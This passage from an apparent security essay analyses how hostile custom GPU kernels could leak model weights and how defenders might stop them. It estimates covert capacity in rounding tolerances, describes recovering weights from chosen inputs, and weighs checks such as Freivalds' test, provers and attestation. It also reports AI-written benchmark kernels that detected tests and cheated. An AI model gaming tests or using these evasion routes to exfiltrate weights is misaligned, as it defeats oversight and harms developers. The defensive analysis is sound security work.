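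Several benchmarks from 2026 are stricter. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that multiply the standard inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, which changed the results on 14% of the problems. Some of the kernels these tests caught were cheating, while others were numerically unstable. Two language models then read the source code of 453 fast kernels that had passed, and a manual review of the kernels both models flagged confirmed four cheats. *KernelGenBench* (2026) scans the code for forbidden calls, among other checks. These checks caught 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per problem and 30 when they had five. *RealisticTritonBench* runs each kernel inside the software that would use it in practice and measures speed and accuracy in separate processes that the kernel cannot reach.

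The cheats in these cases were aimed at a better score and, as far as anyone knows, had nothing to do with weights. Slightly better tests caught most of them. But the cheats show that a kernel can detect a test and behave differently, even when nobody has set out to deceive the testers. Zhang and colleagues concede that a model could anticipate their four fixed sets of inputs, and so can an attacker who knows the test.

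### Why two correct kernels disagree

A live check does not have this weakness, because the kernel cannot return correct outputs during the check and incorrect ones afterwards. But it needs a rule for how closely the kernel's output Y must match the reference, since two correct kernels rarely give exactly the same numbers.

Rounding can make a kernel's output differ from the reference implementation's even when neither has a bug. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, adds the second 0.004 and gets 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then rounds 1.008 to 1.01.

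Each number in Y is the sum of 8,192 products. A fast kernel may divide the sum among several threads and add the parts in whatever order suits the hardware. Both the division and the order may change with the shape of X. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) write in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* that optimised kernels are "almost never bit-wise equivalent" to the reference, because most optimisations change the order of the arithmetic.

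Testers therefore allow a tolerance, the numerical difference that they accept as rounding error. A common rule accepts a result y if

|y − reference| ≤ a + r·|reference|,

where a is the absolute tolerance and r the relative tolerance. For bfloat16, Zhang and colleagues set both to 0.01. Such a rule is reasonable when the aim is to find bugs. For secrecy, the important question is how many different values it accepts.

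### What a tolerance lets through

Bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values from 1 up to 2, another 128 from 2 up to 4, and so on, so values between 1 and 2 are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. If the reference value is 1.5 and the relative tolerance is 1.6%, the rule accepts anything within 0.024 of 1.5, ignoring the absolute tolerance. That is three steps in each direction. Counting 1.5 itself, the kernel can output any of seven values, so that number can carry log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits.

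The count depends on where the reference value lies between two powers of two. The table gives rough ranges for the running example, in which Y has 33,554,432 numbers. One free bit per number adds up to 4 MiB.

| Rule for each number | Accepted values | Free bits | Capacity per call | Calls needed to carry W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1.6% of the reference | 5–9 | 2.3–3.2 | 9–13 MiB | 11–14 |
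| Within 1% of the reference | 3–5 | 1.6–2.3 | 6–9 MiB | 14–21 |
| Either of two neighbouring values | 2 | 1 | 4 MiB | 32 |
| Equal to the reference | 1 | 0 | 0 | No number suffices |

Even the loosest rule in the table cuts the leak by at least four fifths from the 64 MiB that a shape check allows. This is useful but far from enough. With one free bit per number, a 1 TB model would fit in the last digits of about 238,000 outputs, which would take about four minutes to produce at an assumed 1,000 calls a second.

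The absolute tolerance can be much worse. Suppose the reference value is 0.01 and both tolerances are 0.01, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. The rule then accepts everything from −0.0001 to 0.0201. Bfloat16 values are dense near zero, so about 30,000 of the 65,536 bit patterns fall in this range, and the number can carry nearly 15 bits of hidden data out of its 16. If all of Y were about this size, a kernel could hide almost 60 MiB in it and still pass the check. The defender cannot set the absolute tolerance to zero, because even a correct kernel can have a large relative error when the terms of a sum nearly cancel. A better rule would set the tolerance for each number according to the size of the terms summed to produce it.

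(The last digits matter most when the reader sees Y without X, since someone with enough of both can solve for W anyway.)

The check can be much tighter if the reference keeps more digits than Y does. Kernels usually add up the products in a 4-byte format and round to bfloat16 only at the end. Suppose that the sums from two correct kernels differ by at most a thousandth of a bfloat16 step. The rounded results can then differ only if the sum lies within a thousandth of a step of a rounding boundary, as about 0.2% of numbers do. The check could require an exact match for all the others. That would leave about 67,000 free bits, or 8 KiB, per call, so leaking W would take 16,000 calls instead of 32. The thousandth is an assumption, and sums that nearly cancel would need a larger tolerance, but the example shows how much a defender gains by calculating the tolerance instead of picking a round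 number.

### Comparing exactly

To get from 8 KiB to zero, the defender has to fix the order of the additions and every rounding step, as delimited release also requires, and accept only output that matches the reference bit for bit. The kernel must therefore be deterministic, always giving the same bits for the same inputs. It helps if the kernel is also batch-invariant, so that a token's results don't depend on how many other tokens are processed with it. Otherwise the reference has to recreate the whole batch to reproduce one row.

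Summing in a fixed order makes a kernel slower, especially for small inputs. When a model generates one token at a time, Y is a single row, which makes only 64 tiles of width 128. According to Driscoll and colleagues, a modern GPU may have hundreds of processors to work on such tiles. A fast kernel uses more of them by splitting each long sum among several processors and adding the parts at the end. A batch-invariant kernel can do this only if it splits the sums the same way for large batches, which don't need splitting.

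A more basic problem with exact comparison is that if a trusted program recomputes all of Y, the developer already has the correct answer and doesn't need the custom kernel's copy. The developer would have to run both the slow computation and the fast one, and wait for the slow one. Comparing every result in full, even within a tolerance, therefore removes the reason to use the kernel. A live check is worth having only if it takes much less computation than the work it checks.

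### Checking a product with random numbers

Matrix multiplication has such a check in Freivalds' test, which Slalom also uses. Trusted code picks a column r of random numbers, which it keeps from the kernel, and tests whether

Yr = X(Wr).

If Y = XW, then Yr = X(Wr) for every column vector r. The right-hand side takes little compute because the trusted code multiplies W by r and then X by the resulting column, instead of multiplying X by W.

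For example, let X be the row (1, 1) and let W have the rows (2, 0) and (3, 4), so the correct Y is (5, 4). With r = (1, −1), Wr is (2, −1), and Yr and X(Wr) both equal 1. A kernel that returned (6, 4) would fail, since 6 − 4 = 2. A kernel that returned (6, 5) would pass, but it would fail for r = (1, 1), where Yr is 11 and X(Wr) is 9. If every entry of r is 1 or −1 at random, a wrong Y passes one round with probability at most one half. The probability that it passes 20 rounds is below one in a million.

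In the running example, one round takes 134 million multiplications, against 275 billion for the full product, so 20 rounds take about 1% as many. The trusted code still has to read X, W and Y, which takes as much memory traffic as the full product, so the proportion of time saved is smaller than the reduction in multiplications. During inference, though, W stays the same, so the trusted code can compute Wr once and reuse it as long as r stays secret. It can then check a single token's row with about 16,000 multiplications per round, without reading W.

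All of this assumes exact arithmetic. In bfloat16, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even for an honest kernel, so the test has to allow for a small difference. An honest kernel's rounding error is up to half a step for each number. Over a row of 8,192 numbers with random signs, these errors typically add up to about 26 steps if the steps are all about the same size. If a hostile kernel hid a bit in the last digit of every number, it would move about half of them by one step and raise the typical difference to 69 steps, which the trusted code would detect. If it used only one number in a thousand, the typical difference would rise from 26.1 to 26.2 steps, too little to detect in a single call. The kernel could still leak about 4 KiB per call this way, enough to leak W in 32,000 calls.

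One remedy is to let trusted code do the final rounding. The kernel returns its sums in the 4-byte format. The trusted code applies Freivalds' test to those sums, using higher-precision arithmetic, and then rounds them to bfloat16. If honest errors are about a thousandth of a bfloat16 step, they add up to about 0.09 steps per row, so the test can detect one number that is off by a full step. A kernel could still nudge some numbers that lie very close to a rounding boundary. The extra pass doubles the memory traffic, from 256 to 512 MiB.

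Like masking, Freivalds' test is of little use for fused kernels. If a kernel applies an activation function before it writes its output, the trusted code never receives Y and so cannot compute Yr.

### Recomputing a random sample

Trusted code can instead recompute a random part of the output with the reference implementation, which also works for fused kernels. If it recomputes a random 1% of calls in full, a kernel that alters 300 calls escapes detection with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

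A checker that samples calls can detect a leak too late. On average, it finds the first mismatch at the hundredth altered call, and if each altered output carries 64 MiB, the attacker may have received more than 6 GiB by then. If the comparison happens hours later, the attacker may already have the whole model. Trusted code therefore has to hold results back until it has checked the sample, and stop the kernel at the first mismatch.

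The defender can do far better for the same amount of arithmetic by recomputing 1% of the numbers in every call rather than every number in 1% of calls. The kernel then risks detection whenever it alters even one number.

| What the checker samples at 1% | Most that one altered unit can carry | Carried by 100 altered units |
|---|---|---|
| Whole calls | 64 MiB | 6.25 GiB |
| Tiles of 128 by 128 | 32 KiB | 3.1 MiB |
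| Single numbers | 2 bytes | 200 bytes |

Recomputing scattered entries of XW takes more memory traffic than the amount of arithmetic suggests, because the entries draw on nearly all the rows of X and columns of W. Recomputing small tiles instead is a reasonable compromise. The kernel must also be unable to predict which entries the checker will pick.

If the comparison tolerates either of two neighbouring values for each number, the kernel can hide data in that choice throughout its output, and no amount of sampling will reveal it. The figures in the table require an exact match, so the kernel's author would have to declare an order of additions and keep to it, and the reference would have to follow the same order. For a kernel that can do this, sampled exact recomputation is probably the best live check, because it keeps most of the kernel's speed and lets an attacker leak almost no data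 through the values of Y.

### Comparing how a kernel runs

*ShadowScope* compares a kernel's behaviour, rather than its output, with a known-good run. GPU counters record, for example, how many instructions a kernel has executed and how often it has loaded or stored data. The system records these counts over time while trusted kernels run undisturbed, then records them again later and measures how closely the two patterns match. It raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row.

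In tests on Nvidia GPUs, it detected 96% of buffer overflow attacks on average, with false alarms in 9% of normal runs. For the Mind Control attack on neural networks, which makes the GPU skip some of its kernels, the averages were 95% and 2%. Detection was hardest for very short kernels because the counters produced too few readings. A proposed hardware version takes readings more often and slows programs by 4.6% on average.

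These results are for trusted kernels that an attacker hijacks or disturbs from outside. If the kernel is hostile from the start, a recording of its earlier runs already includes the hostile behaviour. A recording of the reference implementation would not help either, because an honest fast kernel also executes different instructions from the reference. The counters count stores but, like address checks, do not capture the values stored. *ShadowScope* could still help detect tampering with a kernel after it has been approved. It would need care, because programs that can read performance counters can also use them to spy on other programs, which is why many systems disable access to them.

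### Proving that two kernels are equivalent

A proof of equivalence would avoid the weaknesses of both tests and live checks. It covers every possible input, so it accounts for any hidden condition. The developer needs only one proof per kernel, and the kernel then runs at full speed. The difficulty is in what exactly the available tools prove.

#### Mirage

*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for faster versions of a computation and confirms that each is equivalent to the original. The program handles multiplication, convolution, division and a limited use of exponentials, which together cover much of a transformer.

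Mirage checks equivalence with random tests in the arithmetic of a finite field, such as the remainders after division by a prime number, where nothing is rounded. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a small share of the points in a large field, so if two of them agree at several random points, they are almost certainly the same. Wu and colleagues extended this principle to the operations above and report that further tests can make the chance of error as small as desired. But Driscoll and colleagues say that the underlying procedure lacks a proof of soundness.

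For a defender, Mirage's main limitation is that it cannot vet a researcher's CUDA kernel. It examines only its own candidates, which it represents as graphs of operations. It may still make some of those kernels unnecessary, since the versions it found ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as existing ones.

#### Volta

Volta, the tool that Driscoll and colleagues built, examines finished code. It reads PTX, Nvidia's intermediate code, so it does not matter whether a person, a language model or a compiler wrote the kernel.

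Volta replaces every input number with a symbol and follows each thread through the code to get a formula for each output number, such as x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. It does the same for the reference, then proves that the two formulas are equal or finds that they are not. It also checks that no threads conflict over the same memory. This exposed errors in three of the seven kernels in a widely cited Nvidia tutorial.

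Volta proved that seven versions of matrix multiplication were equivalent to simple references. The fastest reached 95% of the speed of Nvidia's library. Volta also verified several forms of FlashAttention, three multiplication kernels written by Claude Code, and an AI-written convolution kernel that ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's. The longest of these checks took under three minutes.

To follow the code this way, Volta needs all shapes in advance, and it rejects any kernel where the data determine an address or the next instruction. That excludes kernels that sort or pick the largest values. Volta also doesn't support square roots, which normalisation kernels commonly use. But the ban on data-dependent addresses and branches helps secrecy by removing two ways for W to affect the running time.

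In its published tests, Volta compared only one group of threads in each kernel, assuming that all groups behave alike. A hostile author could make the other groups behave differently. For the fastest multiplication kernel, checking one tile took about 128 seconds, and the full output had 4,096 tiles. Checking them all would take about six days on one processor core, or just over an hour on the 128-core test machine if it had enough memory. That is practical for one kernel and one shape, but a developer may need proofs for many shapes, and Driscoll and colleagues warn that checking every group might take too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

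The other gap is that Volta ignores rounding. It treats all numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision and assumes that converting between number formats changes nothing. It would reject a kernel that added a small amount derived from W to each result, because the formula would be different. But it would accept any kernel whose formula is mathematically equal to the reference's, even if the two round differently, and rounding errors depend on W. A proof of this kind makes the last digits much harder to exploit, but it doesn't show how much information about W they can still carry.

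#### ProofWright

ProofWright, by Chatterjee and colleagues, uses language models to write the proofs and conventional tools to check them. On the 100 simplest KernelBench problems, it proved that 74 of the AI-written kernels access memory safely and have no conflicts between threads. It proved full equivalence with the reference for 14.

In all 14 kernels, each thread computes one output number, and most of the kernels apply an activation function or something similar. ProofWright could not handle kernels that add up results across threads, and it does not yet support the tensor-core instructions that fast multiplication kernels rely on. Kernels for activation functions usually receive no weights, so ProofWright's full proofs mainly cover the kernels a defender is least worried about.

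The proofs also depend on a step that no tool checks. A language model translates the proven formula into a statement about the CUDA code, and Chatterjee and colleagues compared the two by hand. In their paper's ReLU example, the proven formula is (x + |x|)/2, but the printed statement and kernel both have x + |x|/2. For x = 2, the first correctly gives 2 and the second gives 3. This may only be a slip in preparing the paper, but a checking tool would accept the printed kernel because it matches the mistaken statement.

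#### Real numbers and actual bits

| | Mirage | Volta | ProofWright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | Graphs that it generates itself | PTX code from any author | CUDA source code |
| Kernels shown equivalent | Multiplication, normalisation and attention, among others | Multiplication, convolution, reduction and attention, for fixed shapes | Element-wise kernels |
| Method | Random tests in a finite field | Proof over the real numbers | Proof over integers or real numbers |
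| Covers floating-point rounding | No | No | No |

None of the three tools proves that a kernel returns the same bits as the reference. Such a proof would rule out leaks through the last digits of the output. Driscoll and colleagues did not attempt it because a tool that strict would probably reject many of the most heavily optimised kernels for reordering their sums, which is a legitimate optimisation. Calculating the largest possible rounding error does not help much either, because contrived inputs make it enormous.

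A strict proof might still be practical for a narrower class of kernels. The tool could treat each floating-point operation as a black box and require the kernel to perform the same operations on the same numbers, in the same order, as the reference. A kernel that differs from the reference only in how it moves data, for example by keeping pieces of W in fast memory for longer, could pass. A kernel that splits its sums among threads or uses tensor cores could pass only if the reference did so in the same way.

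## Keeping custom kernels away from weights

A custom kernel can hide weights in its output only if it receives them. A developer could pass weights only to trusted kernels, such as the vendor's multiplication kernels, and give custom kernels only other tensors, instead of checking what custom kernels write. This would make the argument's first premise false for custom kernels. Researchers could still write many of the kernels they care about, since standard attention, softmax and fixed activation functions need no weights.

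### Labels that follow each tensor

To enforce the rule, the developer has to know which tensors contain weights. Trusted code can label each weight tensor when it loads the model, then derive the label of each operation's result in the graph from the labels of its operands. If the program passes a labelled tensor to a custom kernel, trusted code rejects the program before it runs. The custom kernel is an opaque node in the graph, but the check can assume that each of its outputs depends on all of its operands.

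Researchers already use labels of this kind to keep users' data apart. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov et al., 2025) describes a checker that analyses a model's graph and proves that no user's input can affect another user's answer in the same batch. Using it, the researchers found more than 200 models on Hugging Face that broke this separation by accident, because dynamic quantization can derive one scaling factor from the whole batch.

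A check of the graph assumes that the program will run as the graph describes. But software on the host passes the actual addresses to each kernel, and a compromised host could pass the address of W where the graph has X. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, demonstrated such an attack on vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. They made vLLM give an unmodified attention kernel the first user's data for every request, so a user who had introduced himself as Bob got a reply that began "Hello, Alice!"

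Their system, GIFT, prevents this with a small trusted monitor, the only program that can launch kernels. The monitor records who owns each contiguous block of GPU memory and puts the model's parameters in a separate category. It launches only kernels that the operator has registered, and GIFT analyses each one in advance to determine how data can flow from its operands to its outputs. The monitor then applies the resulting rules on the CPU while the GPU works. This reduces throughput by at most 5%, whereas tracking every instruction on the GPU can make kernels three times slower.

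A developer could use the same kind of monitor to withhold weights from custom kernels. The monitor would also have to check the bounds of each buffer so that a kernel could not read beyond its operands, and on-chip memory would have to be free of leftover weights.

### Deciding the hard cases

A single label cannot distinguish copies of weights from tensors that merely depend on them, so a workable scheme has two. Only trusted kernels may read a tensor labelled "weight". Custom kernels may read a tensor labelled "derived", but it may leave the protected area only through a trusted release step.

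| Tensor | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transpose of W | Weight | The same numbers in another order |
| W cast to another number format | Weight | A working copy, even at 4 bits |
| Shard of W on one accelerator | Weight | The shards add up to W |
| W merged with an adapter | Weight | W with a small change |
| Adapter on its own | Derived | Of little use without W |
| Optimizer state | Weight | Often includes a more precise copy of W |
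| Gradient for W | Weight | Over a training run, the gradients can reveal the change in W |
| Gradient for X | Derived | Depends on W, as activations do |
| Checkpoint | Weight | Contains the weights and usually the optimizer state |
| Activations | Derived | Depend on W without normally being a copy |

A label should belong to a region of memory, not to a name in the program, because a framework usually transposes a matrix without moving any numbers. It only records that later operations should read the same memory in a different order. A cast, however, writes new memory, so trusted code has to label the new region too.

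Exempting small shards would be unsafe, because a kernel that received a different one on each call could collect all of W. The short lists of learned scales in normalisation kernels are better candidates for an exemption. A list of 8,192 scales takes up 16 KiB, or 1/8,192 of the size of W, and researchers often want to write their own normalisation kernels. The exemption should name the exact tensors rather than set a size limit, because each row of W is also 16 KiB and a kernel could then receive W one row at a time.

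An adapter is a small addition to a model that developers can train without changing the original weights. It is often a product BA of two thin matrices. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 262,144 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. For speed, developers may merge the adapter into the model by computing W + BA. A researcher who trained the adapter knows A and B and could subtract BA from the merged matrix to recover W, so the merged matrix needs the stricter label. If the fine-tuning is also secret, the adapter needs that label too.

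Optimizers usually keep running averages of the gradients, and often a higher-precision copy of the weights. Labelling all of this "weight" makes little difference to most researchers, because the optimizer kernel reads W and has to be trusted anyway, but it prevents research on new optimizers. As a compromise, a custom kernel could compute the update from the gradients and their averages, and a trusted kernel could subtract it from W. Writing the update in 4-byte numbers and reading it back adds 512 MiB of memory traffic per training step for W alone. The developer would also have to relabel the gradients and averages as "derived" and be especially strict about releasing them.

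A custom kernel may still compute the gradient for W, because that requires only X and the gradient for Y. The kernel writes the result but is not allowed to read it afterwards. A hostile kernel could damage the model by writing a wrong gradient, but it could not read W.

Checkpoints take weights out of the graph altogether. The labels exist only while the program is running, and an ordinary file has none. Trusted code should therefore encrypt each checkpoint as it writes it, and restore the labels when it loads the file again. (Activation checkpointing, despite its name, saves activations for the backward pass, and these stay derived.)

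### Why labels alone are not enough

The label for activations is the weak point of this scheme. The first layer's activations depend on weights, and so does everything the model computes from them, including the final text. If every result inherited the label "weight", no custom kernel could run after the first layer and nobody could read that text. Some trusted operation therefore has to lower the label from "weight" to "derived", and the obvious candidate is the trusted multiplication.

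Separating users from each other is easier, because the correct answer to Alice does not depend on Bob's prompt. A checker can therefore forbid every flow of data between the two users. In GIFT, everything the model computes from a user's prompt belongs to that user, even though it also depends on the model's parameters.

More detailed tracking would not help. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018) describes an early scheme that modified GPU programs so that each thread tracked sensitive data through each instruction. Like static analysis, it could not distinguish an honest multiplication kernel from a hostile one, because Y depends on W in both.

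Lowering the label is safe only if Y does not reveal W, and that depends on X.

### Recovering weights from correct products

Multiplying an identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, by W gives W. In the running example X has 4,096 rows, so the top half of an 8,192 by 8,192 identity matrix fits in one call and the bottom half in a second. A correct multiplication kernel then returns the two halves of W. They are exact because each sum has only one nonzero term. Both results would carry the label "derived".

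Rejecting identity matrices would not solve the problem. Suppose that W is a column of two unknown numbers, w₁ and w₂. The row (1, 1) gives the product 5 and the row (1, −1) gives −1, so

w₁ + w₂ = 5 and w₁ − w₂ = −1.

Adding the two equations gives 2w₁ = 4, so w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 3. The same method works for the full matrix. Take any 8,192 rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others, and stack them into a square matrix X. If Y contains their exact products, then

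W = X⁻¹Y.

The gradient for X is also a product with weights, so the backward pass has the same weakness.

Rounding in Y gives little protection against someone who can choose X. With suitable rows of X, they can recover a typical weight with an error about as large as bfloat16's own rounding error. Someone limited to activations from ordinary text would probably need many more rows, because those rows may be close to linear combinations of one another, which magnifies the rounding errors.

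Fewer than 8,192 rows leave part of W undetermined. After 4,096 independent rows, for example, each column of W still has 4,096 unknown dimensions. A developer could therefore count the rows each person has read for each matrix and cap the total well below 8,192. This would be tolerable for occasional debugging, but not for a researcher who studies activations for a living, because a single 10,000-token document already exceeds the limit.

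### Who chooses the inputs and who sees the results

Besides withholding W from custom kernels, the rule therefore has to cover who chooses X and who sees Y. A customer on the internet normally sees only text and chooses only the words of a prompt, which trusted code converts into activations. A researcher who can write tensors directly into the middle of a model and read the results has far more power to recover W.

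Custom kernels can have that power too. In a transformer's feed-forward network, a normalisation kernel may write the input X of a multiplication by W, and an activation function may read the output Y. If both are custom kernels, together they can obtain W from the trusted kernel between them, even though neither has W as an operand. The second can then pass W on in the activations it writes.

The defender can stop the first kernel from choosing X by recomputing a random sample of its output exactly. This is easier than checking a multiplication kernel, because normalisation takes little arithmetic. Forbidding custom kernels on both sides of the same multiplication would also help, though a custom kernel further along would still receive numbers computed from Y. The remaining protection is the label "derived", which keeps activations from leaving the protected area unchecked.

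The people who arrange trusted operations into a graph need watching too. Küchler and colleagues used only a few standard operators, and no custom kernels, to build backdoors that passed one user's output to another.

### Composition attacks

Such leaks are composition attacks, which Thiergart and colleagues say current accelerators lack mechanisms to prevent. They are mainly concerned with a compromised host computer that issues approved operations in a harmful order. Signing each operation does not stop this, because every operation the host uses has a valid signature.

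The SL5 Standard suggests two remedies. The first is for the accelerator's firmware to attest the sequence of tasks, so that the accelerator runs only approved operations in an approved order. The second is for the developer to allow only fused kernels that have been verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. For example, if one kernel runs a whole layer, the host cannot supply its own X or read Y partway through.

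The first remedy requires firmware changes, so it probably needs the chip manufacturer's cooperation. Thiergart and colleagues point out that hardware security features take years to develop. The second remedy does not need the manufacturer's cooperation, but it may be more complex for the developer to implement, and existing verification tools do not cover rounding. One of the draft's open questions is whether either remedy is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals.

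### GuardAIn: attesting the sequence of tasks

The standard's example of the first remedy is Ascend-CC, a design by researchers at Huawei and ETH Zurich that first appeared in *ASCEND-CC* (2024). *GUARDAIN*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, presents the later version and was accepted at a 2025 IEEE security conference. The design runs on the Ascend 910A, an accelerator that Huawei calls a neural processing unit (NPU).

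GuardAIn is for three parties who do not trust one another: the owner of a model, a user with private data, and a cloud provider that runs the machines. Only the NPU is trusted. The attacker may control the host's operating system, the NPU's driver and frameworks such as PyTorch. The protocol works as follows:

1. The NPU starts only with firmware that its manufacturer has signed. The model's owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the NPU, which also sends them a signed statement of its firmware version.
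2. The owner encrypts the weights and the machine code of every operator (a kernel or a memory copy). For each operator, the owner computes an authentication code, a short checksum that nobody can produce without the key. A further code covers the whole list in order.
3. The host copies the encrypted model to the NPU and writes a queue of tasks, each with the address at which an operator's code starts. The user receives these addresses and the owner's code for the list, and authenticates both with the user's own key.
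4. When the host asks the NPU to run the model, the firmware first removes the host's access to the NPU's memory and to the queue.
5. The firmware checks the addresses in the queue. A trusted program on the NPU decrypts the operators and checks each of them and their order. Only then does it decrypt the weights.
6. After the run, the NPU encrypts the result with the user's key and gives the host access to the encrypted result. It overwrites the old input before accepting another.

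If a hostile host adds a task that copies part of the weights into the result, the sequence no longer matches in step 5, so the NPU never decrypts the weights. The NPU also will not place an output in memory that is already in use, so the host cannot declare the weights' own region to be the output.

Dhar and colleagues measured the slowdown for prompts of about 2,000 tokens. Inference took 0.91% longer on GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters, and 0.028% longer on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. The extra work is mostly encryption, which grows more slowly with the length of the prompt than the model's own computation does. The smallest model slowed down more on short prompts, by 16% at 50 tokens. Loading a model also takes longer, but this happens only once per session. Training a small language model took 0.16% longer.

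The figures are for a single NPU and models of up to 13 billion parameters. A frontier model needs many accelerators, which would have to encrypt the data they exchange. The prototype encrypted at most 6.1 gigabytes per second, while the link between two of these NPUs carries 60. Dhar and colleagues say that closing this gap would require dedicated encryption hardware. They also exclude side channels and denial of service, so a developer would still have to control running time separately.

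### What an attested sequence leaves open

Attestation shows that the approved operators ran in the approved order, but the authentication codes still match if one of those operators is malicious. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that faulty operator code could let an attacker copy part of the model's parameters into the user's output, and they treat this as outside GuardAIn's scope.

This is reasonable in their setting, because the operators come from the model's owner, who doesn't want to leak the weights. A malicious owner might want to steal the user's data, but the NPU encrypts the output so that only the user can read it. That encryption doesn't protect the weights from a thief who is allowed to read the output. In an AI laboratory, the thief may be a researcher who wrote one of the operators, and the laboratory would authenticate that operator along with the rest.

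A sequence can pass every check and still leak the weights. Dhar and colleagues illustrate their design with a program that loads two matrices, multiplies them and returns the product. If one matrix were W and the user chose the other, the program would still pass and could return W. Somebody therefore has to judge whether a sequence is safe before approving it. GuardAIn can then guarantee that the sequence's protective steps, such as a limit on the number of queries, run.

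The paper's check covers where each operator's code starts. To restrict operands, the developer would also have to attest which tensors each task passes to its operator, since Shi and colleagues caused their leak by giving a benign kernel the wrong data.

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Orenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a finer form of attestation, which covers the path a program takes through its code on both CPU and GPU. This could expose a kernel that takes an unexpected branch, but a hostile kernel can still leak the weights by taking the same path on every call and writing different values.

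### Letting users choose only the schedule

Researchers often write a custom multiplication kernel only to speed up the multiplication, not to change the result. Some programming languages allow such speedups without letting the user write the kernel. The user states what to compute, such as Y = XW, and separately gives a schedule, which specifies the tile sizes, the loop order and which data to keep in on-chip memory. The compiler then generates the code.

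Halide introduced this separation for image processing, and TVM applied it to machine learning, with an automatic search for good schedules. In Exo, the user instead transforms a simple program step by step, and the compiler checks that each step preserves the result.

Schedules help with secrecy because their author never writes an instruction that stores a number. The developer supplies the definition Y = XW, and the author fixes the schedule before the kernel runs, so W cannot influence the schedule. Two schedules may add the products in different orders and round differently, but each gives one definite answer as long as the compilers do not reorder sums on their own. The output is then the declared result and carries no extra information. Because Y is still computed from W, the developer still has to control both X and Y.

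The defender has to close some loopholes. Halide programs can call outside functions, and TVM and Exo let users add hardware instructions by supplying both a description and the code that implements it. The compiler relies on the user to make sure the two match. A hostile author could supply a harmless description with malicious code that doesn't match it, so only the developer should be able to add instructions.

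A schedule-only rule loses some performance, because new accelerators often have features that the scheduling language does not yet support. It hinders research more. FlashAttention, for example, is fast because it processes the keys in pieces and corrects its earlier partial results as it goes. Reordering the loops of ordinary attention would not produce this calculation, even though the mathematical result is the same. A researcher with such an idea would have to ask the developer to approve a new definition.

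### Hooks for small functions

Other systems provide a finished kernel with a hook where the user can insert a small function. CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of templates for multiplication kernels, has a hook in the epilogue, the last stage of the kernel. The user's function can process each finished sum there before it leaves the chip. A researcher could use it to try a new activation function while keeping the memory savings of a fused kernel.

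If the function receives only one number from Y and its position, someone who knew Y could work out the function's output without knowing W. The kernel therefore satisfies delimited release whatever the function does. The hook exposes no more than a separate custom kernel that reads Y would.

This holds only under conditions that CUTLASS itself does not impose:

- The function must have no access to memory. An epilogue in CUTLASS is ordinary C++ code inside a kernel that holds pieces of W, so the defender would have to accept functions only in a small language without pointers and translate them.
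- Any additional operand, such as a matrix to add to Y, must not carry the label "weight".
- The kernel should round each sum to bfloat16 before calling the function. Otherwise the function could output digits that rounding would have removed, which makes Y more useful for recovering W.
- The function should contain no loops or branches that depend on the data, because these could affect the running time.

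FlexAttention, a PyTorch feature, provides a hook for a user-written function that changes an attention score, for example to make each token ignore distant ones. A standard attention kernel receives no weights, so the hook helps the defender mainly by restricting X in the next multiplication. Each row that attention produces is an average of the tokens' values. The function can change the proportions of that average, but it cannot write an arbitrary row. FlexAttention functions may also read other tensors, so the labels have to cover those tensors too.

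| System | What the user supplies | Compilers to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Halide | A schedule | Halide, LLVM and, on Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia's driver |
| TVM | A schedule, or limits for an automatic search | TVM and Nvidia's compiler |
| Exo | A series of checked transformations | Exo and a C compiler |
| CUTLASS epilogue | A function of each finished sum | Nvidia's C++ compiler and the translator for the small language |
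| FlexAttention | A function of each attention score | PyTorch's compiler, Triton and Nvidia's compiler |

The developer probably trusts several of these compilers already, because they also build the trusted kernels. But a hostile user can now search for a schedule or function that triggers a compiler bug. For supported kernels and fixed shapes, Volta could reduce this risk by comparing the generated code with the definition.

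Hooks cannot do work that needs more than one number at a time, such as normalising a whole row in a new way. They also have to run after the multiplication, because if a user could apply a function to W first, the kernel would correctly multiply X by an altered matrix, just as the dishonest payroll program correctly averaged altered salaries. A researcher with a new compressed format for weights cannot use a hook, because the kernel has to read and expand W before multiplying. The developer must either refuse the researcher's kernel or review it and add it to the trusted code base.

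## Approving kernels in advance and limiting what leaves

A developer who adds a kernel to the trusted code base accepts that isolation cannot stop it from leaking weights, and relies on review to try to make sure that the kernel does not leak them. If the review misses a leak, a limit on what leaves the protected area can still contain it, because a thief outside cannot use a copy of the weights until it leaves that area.

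### Signing what may run

RAND requires that code in the trusted environment be specified in advance, audited and signed. Thiergart and colleagues set out similar rules for weight enclaves, the isolated zones for systems with direct access to protected weights. An enclave runs only software on the developer's approved list. To get on the list, code must pass tests suited to an attacker with a state's resources and receive a cryptographic signature. The rule covers kernels as well as ordinary programs, and the accelerator itself must check the signature.

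To approve a kernel, the developer signs a fingerprint of its machine code, like the one used in attestation. The accelerator recomputes the fingerprint when it loads the kernel and does not run the kernel if even one bit of the code has changed since approval.

Triton normally compiles a kernel only when the program runs, so the developer has to compile and sign every version in advance, often one for each number format and tensor shape.

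Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so researchers can't try out a changed kernel on the real weights. Researchers may still run code that nobody has fully reviewed in confined environments elsewhere in the developer's network, without access to the protected weights.

Whoever controls the signing key can approve any kernel. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights and their keys, but they let each organisation decide which operations to include. Those operations should include signing kernels, because otherwise one bribed engineer could approve a hostile kernel.

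### Matching the machine code to the source

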